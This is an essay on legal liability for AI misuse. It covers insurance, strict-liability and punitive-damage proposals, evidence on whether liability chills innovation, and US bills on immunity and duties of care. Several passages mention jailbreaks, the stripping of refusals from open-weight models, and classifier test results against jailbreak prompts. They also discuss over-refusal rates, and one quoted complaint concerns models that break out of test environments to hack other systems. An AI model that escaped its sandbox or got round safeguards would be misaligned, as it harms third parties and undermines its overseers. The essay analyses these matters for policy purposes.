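Insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims linked to AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. If a deployer's ordinary policy no longer covers AI claims, victims have even more reason to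 sue the developer.

A few specialists are moving in the other direction. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims over AI tools that perform badly. Misuse is harder to insure than poor performance, because an insurer can test how often a tool makes mistakes, but the amount of misuse depends on what criminals decide to do. Misuse claims may also arrive together, because a jailbreak that works on one account may work on all of them. Ramakrishnan adds that developers will struggle to insure against misuse because the range of possible misuse is so wide.

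In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect the available insurance to influence how much liability is reasonable. That makes sense for compensating victims, who get nothing from a judgment that nobody can pay, but less sense for deterrence, because the risks that insurers avoid may be the ones that developers most need to reduce.

Insurance also affects the total cost of strict liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have cover, such as health insurance. If companies must insure the same injuries again, consumers pay for the second policy through higher prices. Strict liability could then leave the public worse off even if it made AI safer. The argument is good for hospital bills but weaker for many of the losses that misuse causes, because few people are insured against fraud or against humiliation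 by a fake nude photograph.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as they already do to blasting with dynamite. His main argument is that nobody yet knows how to make these models safe, so a company can follow the best current practice and still release a dangerous one. If a company runs the standard tests and someone then jailbreaks its model to run a huge internet scam, he thinks the company would probably escape a negligence claim, even if its engineers knew the guardrails were unlikely to hold.

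That prediction is too strong, because a court can decide that a whole industry's practice is careless, as one did with the tugboats that had no radios. But Weil is right that the victim would have to show what the developer should have done instead, which is difficult if nobody knows. Under strict liability, the developer would have to use its own knowledge to decide whether a release was worth the risk, and it usually knows more about its model than a judge or regulator.

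Some catastrophes would cost more than any company could pay. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, for cases where a model causes a small harm that could easily have been far worse. For example, if a chatbot helped someone make a poison that injured three people, and the same help could have killed thousands, the developer would compensate the three victims and also pay for having created the larger risk.

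This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. For a developer that can pay $1bn at a time, the limit is $1 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $10bn, and Weil accepts that a system of government approval might then be necessary.

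Critics of this plan object that a jury would have to put a price on a disaster that did not happen, and Weil himself says that researchers still need to develop ways to estimate such risks. Critics also say that developers might learn to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. The reply to this second objection, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, so that developers pay most for the incidents that reveal most about the larger danger. This is sensible in theory, but the jury would also have to estimate how closely the risks are linked.

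American constitutional law is another obstacle to Weil's punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's awards could be thousands of times the compensation and would be based mostly on danger to people outside the lawsuit.

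Weil also responds to the claim that strict liability would hold back useful AI. He argues that if a model's benefits outweigh its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm through higher prices. In the worked example, the users whom Safeguard B would block stand to lose $500m, so they should be willing to pay an extra $100m to cover the damages. The developer could then leave B out and still make money.

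Weil's answer works when the people who benefit are customers and the developer can charge them more. It fails when the benefit goes to someone else, such as a patient whose doctor used a free chatbot to find the right diagnosis. It also fails if the developer can't tell blocked users from everyone else and so can't ask them to pay. The problem is worst for open-weight developers, because they usually charge nothing.

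Ramakrishnan also objects that liability discourages developers from looking for risks and publishing what they find, since their own reports could be used against them in court. This especially worries him because society relies on developers to discover the dangers of new models. The objection applies to negligence as well, and he concludes that liability must be combined with regulation that makes developers investigate. He and two co-authors had earlier called tort law a "gap-filler" until such regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should have the leading role because it directly addresses the risks that developers impose on others.

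By February 2026 Weil was also proposing compulsory insurance, with the required cover increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). This would partly solve the problem of start-ups with too little to lose, provided insurers were willing to sell the cover. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a model bill for strict liability, summarised in its *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager*.

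### Does liability discourage innovation?

The few good studies of this question have mixed results, and none concerns AI. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturing companies with different liability costs. At the average cost, liability raised research spending relative to company size by 15%. Low and moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less. The increase in research was mostly on products rather than manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that companies were trying to design safer products. But the study compared different companies at one time, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

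*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that liability had a large negative effect on innovation in medical implants. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had much more money. The study counts 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40m.

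DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and several other large suppliers also left the market. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Suppliers lost very little revenue by leaving, since sales for implants were about 0.005% of sales of the same materials to other industries.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which drew most of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The decline affected both small and large companies, and both minor and important inventions. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests the shortage of materials caused much of the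 decline. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects a company that supplies materials or parts for implants, as long as the company does not help design, test or make the implant and what it supplies is not itself dangerous or defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss it from a lawsuit before its legal costs mount up. Implant patenting recovered within about five years. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence that the Act worked, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and given stronger promises to cover their suppliers' legal costs.

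They estimate that the lack of these devices costs at least $4.1bn a year. The estimate doesn't fully count any injuries that patients avoided because fewer new implants reached the market, so it can't show whether the liability did more harm than good overall.

Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A developer, like DuPont, sells one general-purpose input to thousands of smaller companies, and a risky use may bring in a tiny share of its revenue. The developer might refuse to serve start-ups that work on drug discovery or suicide prevention but keep selling to law firms and banks. Even a rule that favours developers might not prevent this if they must litigate for years before they win. American law already protected component suppliers when patients sued DuPont.

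The comparison also has limits, because DuPont knew little about jaw surgery and could not change an implant after a surgeon had fitted it, whereas an AI developer designs the model's behaviour and, if it hosts the model, can see what customers do with it. Congress also refused to protect suppliers whose materials were defective. If it copied the 1998 Act for AI, developers and victims would argue over whether a model with weak refusals is defective.

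Lawsuits against the company that made the dangerous product seem to do less lasting damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which usually lasted about seven years, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of the same kind. Applications recovered after the case ended, other kinds of device were unaffected, and the companies did not patent less. The devices they introduced during and after the litigation were safer. A seven-year slowdown would matter much more for AI than for hip joints, because an AI model can be out of date within months.

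The studies suggest that moderate liability does little harm to innovation and may direct it towards safety. The risk to innovation is greatest when a supplier faces large, unpredictable claims from a market in which it earns almost nothing.

### Measuring over-refusal

Safeguard B was a bad idea because it blocked so much lawful use, so it matters how often real safeguards do this. Some of the best figures come from filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 computer-written jailbreak prompts, in which the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a much cheaper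 version that refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

These results suggest that developers can greatly reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness through better engineering. A safeguard that was too blunt to require in 2024 may be reasonable to require in 2026, and a negligence standard can change as safeguards improve.

However, a filter that blocks 0.05% of conversations may block a far larger share of the valuable ones, because a virologist is much more likely to trigger it than someone planning a holiday. Weapons are also unusually easy to filter because few people have a lawful need for detailed help with them, whereas a filter for fraud would have to distinguish fake invoices from real ones.

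The tests are an even weaker measure of harm prevented, which is the other half of the Hand formula. A safeguard that blocks 95% of test prompts may prevent a smaller share of attacks, because some criminals will rephrase their requests or switch to another model. To estimate the effect on crime, researchers would need to compare crimes committed before and after a safeguard was introduced, or across models with different safeguards. Both comparisons are difficult because few victims know which model a criminal used.

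### Tiered access

A developer can also reduce the conflict by giving different users different levels of access. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic first gave one powerful recent model only to certain users, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure, and later released it more widely. Early access lets these users find and fix weaknesses before criminals can use the model. Since February 2026, OpenAI has had a scheme for high-risk cybersecurity work in which users can verify their identity and companies can request access for a whole team.

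A developer can also vary the response by topic. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. If someone asks it about certain risky topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Someone whose harmless question triggers these safeguards therefore still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

In the worked example, tiered access could make Safeguard B worthwhile. Suppose nine-tenths of the lawful use it blocks comes from professionals who can prove who they are. If the developer exempts them, the value of the blocked use falls from $500m to $50m. B then costs society $70m and prevents $100m of harm, so it is worth adopting as long as the identity checks cost less than $30m and few criminals get through them. The developer can also charge the professionals more, which makes Weil's argument about prices more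 realistic.

Tiered access has its own drawbacks. An independent researcher or a small hospital in a poor country may find it hard to qualify, and some people have good reasons not to hand over their identity documents. Criminals can still get access by stealing an approved user's password or by passing the checks themselves. The developer also learns more about its customers from the checks, which could expose it to more claims if its legal duty depends on what it knows.

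### Incentives in the three test cases

In the chatbot case, the most useful safeguard is a person who reviews flagged accounts. Reviewers cost money but block few lawful users, so most of the burden falls on the company, and a court can measure it fairly easily. A negligence rule should be enough to make the company hire them. A filter that refused every question about crowds and weapons would be more like Safeguard B, and strict liability might lead the company to add it anyway.

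In the image case, the company's incentives are distorted in the other direction because it earns subscription fees from the abusers. It would lose more by blocking nudity in uploaded photographs than society would lose in lawful use. Some liability is clearly necessary. But many victims will never discover which tool their abuser used, and those who do may win little compensation for their distress. Even under strict liability, the company could therefore pay far less in damages than the harm it helps to cause.

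In the open-weight case, the main decision is whether to publish the model at all. Negligence may deter release too little if courts look only at the tests the developer ran. Strict liability would probably deter it too much, and could prevent release even if the model's value to researchers and security staff far exceeded the harm from attacks. A court could avoid both problems by asking whether the developer could have taken precautions less burdensome than withholding the model, such as giving hospitals early access.

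## Proposed statutes: immunity, duties of care and safe harbours

Legislators could settle many of these questions instead of leaving them to juries. Some American proposals would give developers immunity from suits over other people's crimes. Others would offer a safe harbour to developers that meet conditions such as publishing a safety plan. A growing number would impose duties on developers or give victims new grounds to sue.

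Congress has passed none of the federal proposals, and any still pending will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto by President Trump could take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill he opposes would need many Republican votes.

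### Immunity from state law

On 20 March 2026 the White House released a three-page framework of recommendations for Congress. It recommends that states should not be able to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*). Federal law would displace state law, which is known as pre-emption, and every developer would be protected, whatever its safeguards. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Ted Cruz supported the framework. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, compare the proposed shield to the firearms Act and Section 230.

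Its protection for developers depends on an ambiguous exception. States could still "enforce laws of general applicability against AI developers and users", including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Negligence law applies to everyone, so on one reading the families in the chatbot case could still sue, and Congress would displace only laws written for AI. Those might include California's AB 316, which stops companies from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

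But the exception concerns states' police powers, and "enforce" suggests action by prosecutors and regulators more than suits by bereaved families. If the exception does not cover private suits, the families could still argue that damages compensate them and do not "penalize" the company, or that they are suing over the company's own failure to review the account and not over the killer's crime. The firearms Act blocks that second argument by barring most suits "resulting from" criminal misuse, and Congress could easily use the same phrase.

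The developer in the open-weight case would gain less because it already has good defences. It would mainly benefit from an earlier dismissal and from protection against any state that later restricted the release of open models.

Congress has since moved away from broad pre-emption. In the spring, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework so far but thought its "sweeping preemption" made it harmful overall. According to McGuireWoods (2026), even that draft would have preserved state common-law remedies, so victims could still have sued for negligence.

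According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version of its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan revised the bill in November to make federal law a minimum that states can exceed. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision.

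### Protection with conditions

ARI (2025), an advocacy group, calls a safe harbour the "carrot" to liability's "stick" and says that companies with immunity can be open about their practices. Immunity would partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that developers will avoid looking for risks if victims can use the results in court.

The US Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced that June, would make a developer immune from liability for its model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card describing the model's training data, tests and risks, and a specification containing the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals about the model's known limits. A developer that acted recklessly would lose this immunity.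 The bill had no co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025).

Lummis denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity" (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). It creates almost no immunity for misuse, because it covers use by professionals serving clients, which excludes the killer in the chatbot case and the hackers in the open-weight case. The bill also defines an error as false, misleading or incomplete output, or a failure to do what the product claims to do, but the help a criminal gets is usually dangerous because it is correct.

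The bill gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a serious new way for its model to fail, and a similar rule would be useful in a law on misuse. A developer that found a fault on 1 March and did nothing would still be immune for an injury on 20 March, but not for one on 10 April that an update would have prevented.

Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026 by Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, addresses much larger harms. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost over $100m in computing. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making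 a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1bn of property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

OpenAI backed SB 3444, which PPC Land describes as a shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would make developers publish safety and child-protection plans and hold them liable if a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. The Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and it will lapse in January if the legislature takes no action.

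The thresholds in SB 3444 are odd because they could protect developers from claims over large harms but not smaller ones. The killer in the chatbot case shot several people, so the families could still sue. If he had used the chatbot to plan an attack that injured 500, the company might owe nothing unless it had been reckless. One hospital's losses would fall far short of $1bn, but the open-weight developer might gain protection if the criminals attacked hundreds of hospitals. Developers already have too little financial reason to prevent harms that exceed their assets, and the bill would take away most of what remains. This is a problem even if, as a supporter could argue, no company can pay for a catastrophe and few insurers will cover one.

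California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to inspect and certify AI models. A developer could have used a certificate as a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. In the chatbot case, the company could have relied on a certificate even though nobody had looked at the killer's account, unless the certifiers also checked how the company handled flagged users. The open-weight developer would have had to convince the certifiers that its model was safe to publish even though others could remove its refusals.

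### Duties of care

California came close to creating a duty of care in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100m to train to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500m of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Neither test case would have reached these thresholds. The state's attorney general would have enforced the law, and victims would have gained no new right to sue. A developer would also have been responsible for cheaply altered copies of its model, including those from which criminals had removed the refusals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous.

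In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, but leaves out the general duty to take reasonable care. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same move from liability to transparency in bills from New York and Michigan, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. Victims cannot sue under SB 53, though a developer's failure to follow its published framework could still be useful evidence in a negligence case.

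Congress is again considering a duty of care. A March 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who declined to endorse the White House framework, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators discussed making companies responsible for designing safe products (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The same draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), so developers would accept a federal duty in exchange for fewer state rules.

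A duty of care would stop the company in the chatbot case from arguing that it was a bystander. The families would still have to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness led to the deaths. In the open-weight case, a duty to prevent foreseeable harm would require the developer to consider tampering before release. A court might read that duty as a ban on publishing the model at all, so the statute should specify whether courts may weigh the benefits of open release.

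### New claims for victims

The most detailed liability proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which US Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced in September 2025. It covers developers of almost any AI system. Victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Hawley compares a dangerous AI product to a defective toy car in his office's statement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).

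The bill's definition of harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and severe distress. Fraud victims and the people in the image case could therefore sue, although most of them would recover nothing under ordinary product liability law. But those claiming careless design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is a harder test to meet than California's.

In the chatbot case, the families could argue under the bill that the company should have built a filter that considered the whole conversation. Their complaint about the ignored flag fits the bill's terms less well, because failing to review one account is not obviously a design flaw. They could bring that claim under state negligence law, which the bill would mostly leave in place.

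The bill treats open-weight developers more harshly than New York's *Robinson* case does. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a change does not count as one if the developer authorised it or should reasonably have anticipated it. Any developer can anticipate that someone will remove its model's refusals. The Future of Life Institute (2026) uses a similar test in its model bill on product liability. The hospital would still have to show that the model was defective, but it could sue, which the European directive would not allow.

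Under the AI LEAD Act, the company that deployed a model can also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's power. An American start-up that builds a product on a Chinese model would take on that risk. The provision would not help the hospital, because the criminals deployed the altered model themselves.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would apply to any suit a victim files after it becomes law, even if the injury happened earlier. This would help people AI has already harmed, but it cannot deter decisions developers have already made. The bill has remained in committee since its introduction.

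Newer proposals focus on AI agents. In October 2026, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm done by the developers' agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released draft text of the broader SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

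Whether the SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers misuse depends on whose intention counts. If the developer's intention counts, the rule could cover almost every crime that someone commits with a model, since the developers in the chatbot and open-weight cases did not intend any harm. If the user's intention counts, the rule would cover neither case, because the killer and the hackers got the results they intended. The second reading fits the sponsors' stated concerns better. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The final text should specify whose intention counts, because the first reading would amount to strict liability for misuse.

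On 30 September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability would change little for users, since fraud and hacking are already crimes, or for developers that deliberately help criminals, since they can already be prosecuted for aiding and abetting. It would change more if Congress made it a crime for developers to be reckless or careless. The company in the chatbot case might then be prosecuted for ignoring the flag. That would deter carelessness even in a company too poor to pay damages, but it would also give engineers a strong reason to refuse anything that resembles misuse.

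Florida is asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Such an order would aim to prevent further injuries, but it would not compensate the families in the chatbot case. It suits the open-weight case better in principle, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. But a court order binds only the company the state has sued, and a judge, without a regulator's staff or test facilities, would have to decide which guardrails were good enough.

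### Does a safe harbour reward care or paperwork?

A safe harbour that requires only the publication of a safety plan would protect a developer that publishes an excellent plan and then ignores it. Requiring developers to follow their plans, as SB 53 does, helps but favours those with vague plans. Suppose one company promises to review every flagged account within a day, and another promises only "appropriate monitoring". If both overlook the same killer's flagged account, only the first has clearly broken its plan, although the second did no better.

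Someone other than the developer should decide what the plan must contain. The proposals differ on who decides and on how much compliance protects the developer in court.

| Law or proposal | Who sets the standard | Effect on a victim's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | The developer, which must be at least as rigorous as its peers | Blocks claims over professionals' use, unless the developer was reckless |
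| Illinois SB 3444 | The developer, the EU or a federal agency | Blocks claims over critical harms, unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Private certifiers that the state approves | Gives a certified developer a defence |
| California SB 53 | Mostly the developer | Creates no new claim or defence |
| AI LEAD Act | Legislators and regulators | Treats compliance as evidence, and a violation as proof of a defect |

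A standard based on what a company's peers do rises as the industry improves, but it also excuses carelessness that the whole industry shares. Negligence law does not accept that excuse. In The T.J. Hooper, tugboat owners were held liable for not equipping their tugs with working radios, even though radios were not standard in the industry. Legislators can set a stricter standard, but a rule that names specific tests may be out of date within months.

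One answer is to let private verifiers compete. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the policy group Fathom, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI and that verifiers should be held accountable for real-world results. Verifiers can update their tests quickly, but a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one. The state could discourage this by withdrawing approval from verifiers whose clients keep having accidents, though catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence.

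The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, because only about five companies build frontier models. The government would need enough staff to keep up with every release. In the meantime, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Such audits would be a better basis for a safe harbour than plans that nobody checks, provided the auditors examine how the company handles misuse after release.

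### Compliance as evidence or a full defence

American product liability law normally treats safety rules as a minimum. Breaking one can prove that a product was defective, but obeying it is only evidence that the product was safe. Obeying the rule isn't conclusive because the regulator may not have considered the risk that injured the victim, or may have written the rule before anyone knew about that risk. The AI LEAD Act follows this approach, though developers may find the difference in treatment unfair.

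Courts sometimes give compliance more weight if a regulator has examined the product itself. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred state claims over the design of a heart catheter that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. The agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each such application. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that went through a quicker process, in which the agency spends about 20 hours and mainly checks whether a new device resembles an old one.

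A published safety plan receives even less scrutiny than the pacemaker did, so it should not be a full defence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, could justify stronger protection, but the defence should cover only the risks the regulator tested for. Approval based on tests for biological weapons, for example, has little bearing on whether a chatbot company should have reviewed a flagged account.

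Full protection makes more sense for the open-weight developer, because all its important decisions come before release. If a regulator had assumed that criminals would remove the model's refusals, tested it without them and still approved publication, a jury would have little reason to second-guess that decision years later. The developer of a hosted model keeps making decisions after approval, and a jury should be able to judge those separately.

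### Should Congress grant immunity?

The best argument for federal immunity is that AI developers serve the whole country with the same model. If a jury in one state decides that a chatbot should refuse questions about ammunition, the developer may also change the answers for hunters in the other forty-nine, who could not vote in that state and were not represented at the trial. Only Congress can weigh a model's national benefits against its harms. The policy analyst Dean Ball makes a related argument in a draft statute, warning that a "patchwork" of state rules on model design and training would burden start-ups and open-source developers most.

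But Ball's draft would preserve the common law, as the Great American AI Act would have. Both distinguish between a state legislature telling every developer how to train its models and a court deciding whether one company was careless. Car manufacturers also sell the same designs nationwide, and they operate under different state tort laws. A developer can vary a hosted model's filters by state more easily than a manufacturer can vary a car's design.

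The main argument against immunity is that Congress has not yet imposed federal duties to replace those that immunity would remove, and that developers would have less reason to support such duties once they were immune. Cooper and colleagues report that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, called the White House framework a "half-measure" and said that pre-emption works only if federal law "effectively replaces what states have built". In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general also objected to a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and in March 2026 more than 50 Republican state lawmakers asked the White House to stop trying to block such laws.

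The argument for a uniform national rule is much stronger for claims about releasing a model than for claims about handling individual accounts. A verdict that a developer should never have published an open-weight model affects researchers and hospitals everywhere, so Congress has good reason to set the rule. If a court instead finds that a company should have closed one flagged account, the company need not change the model for anyone else.
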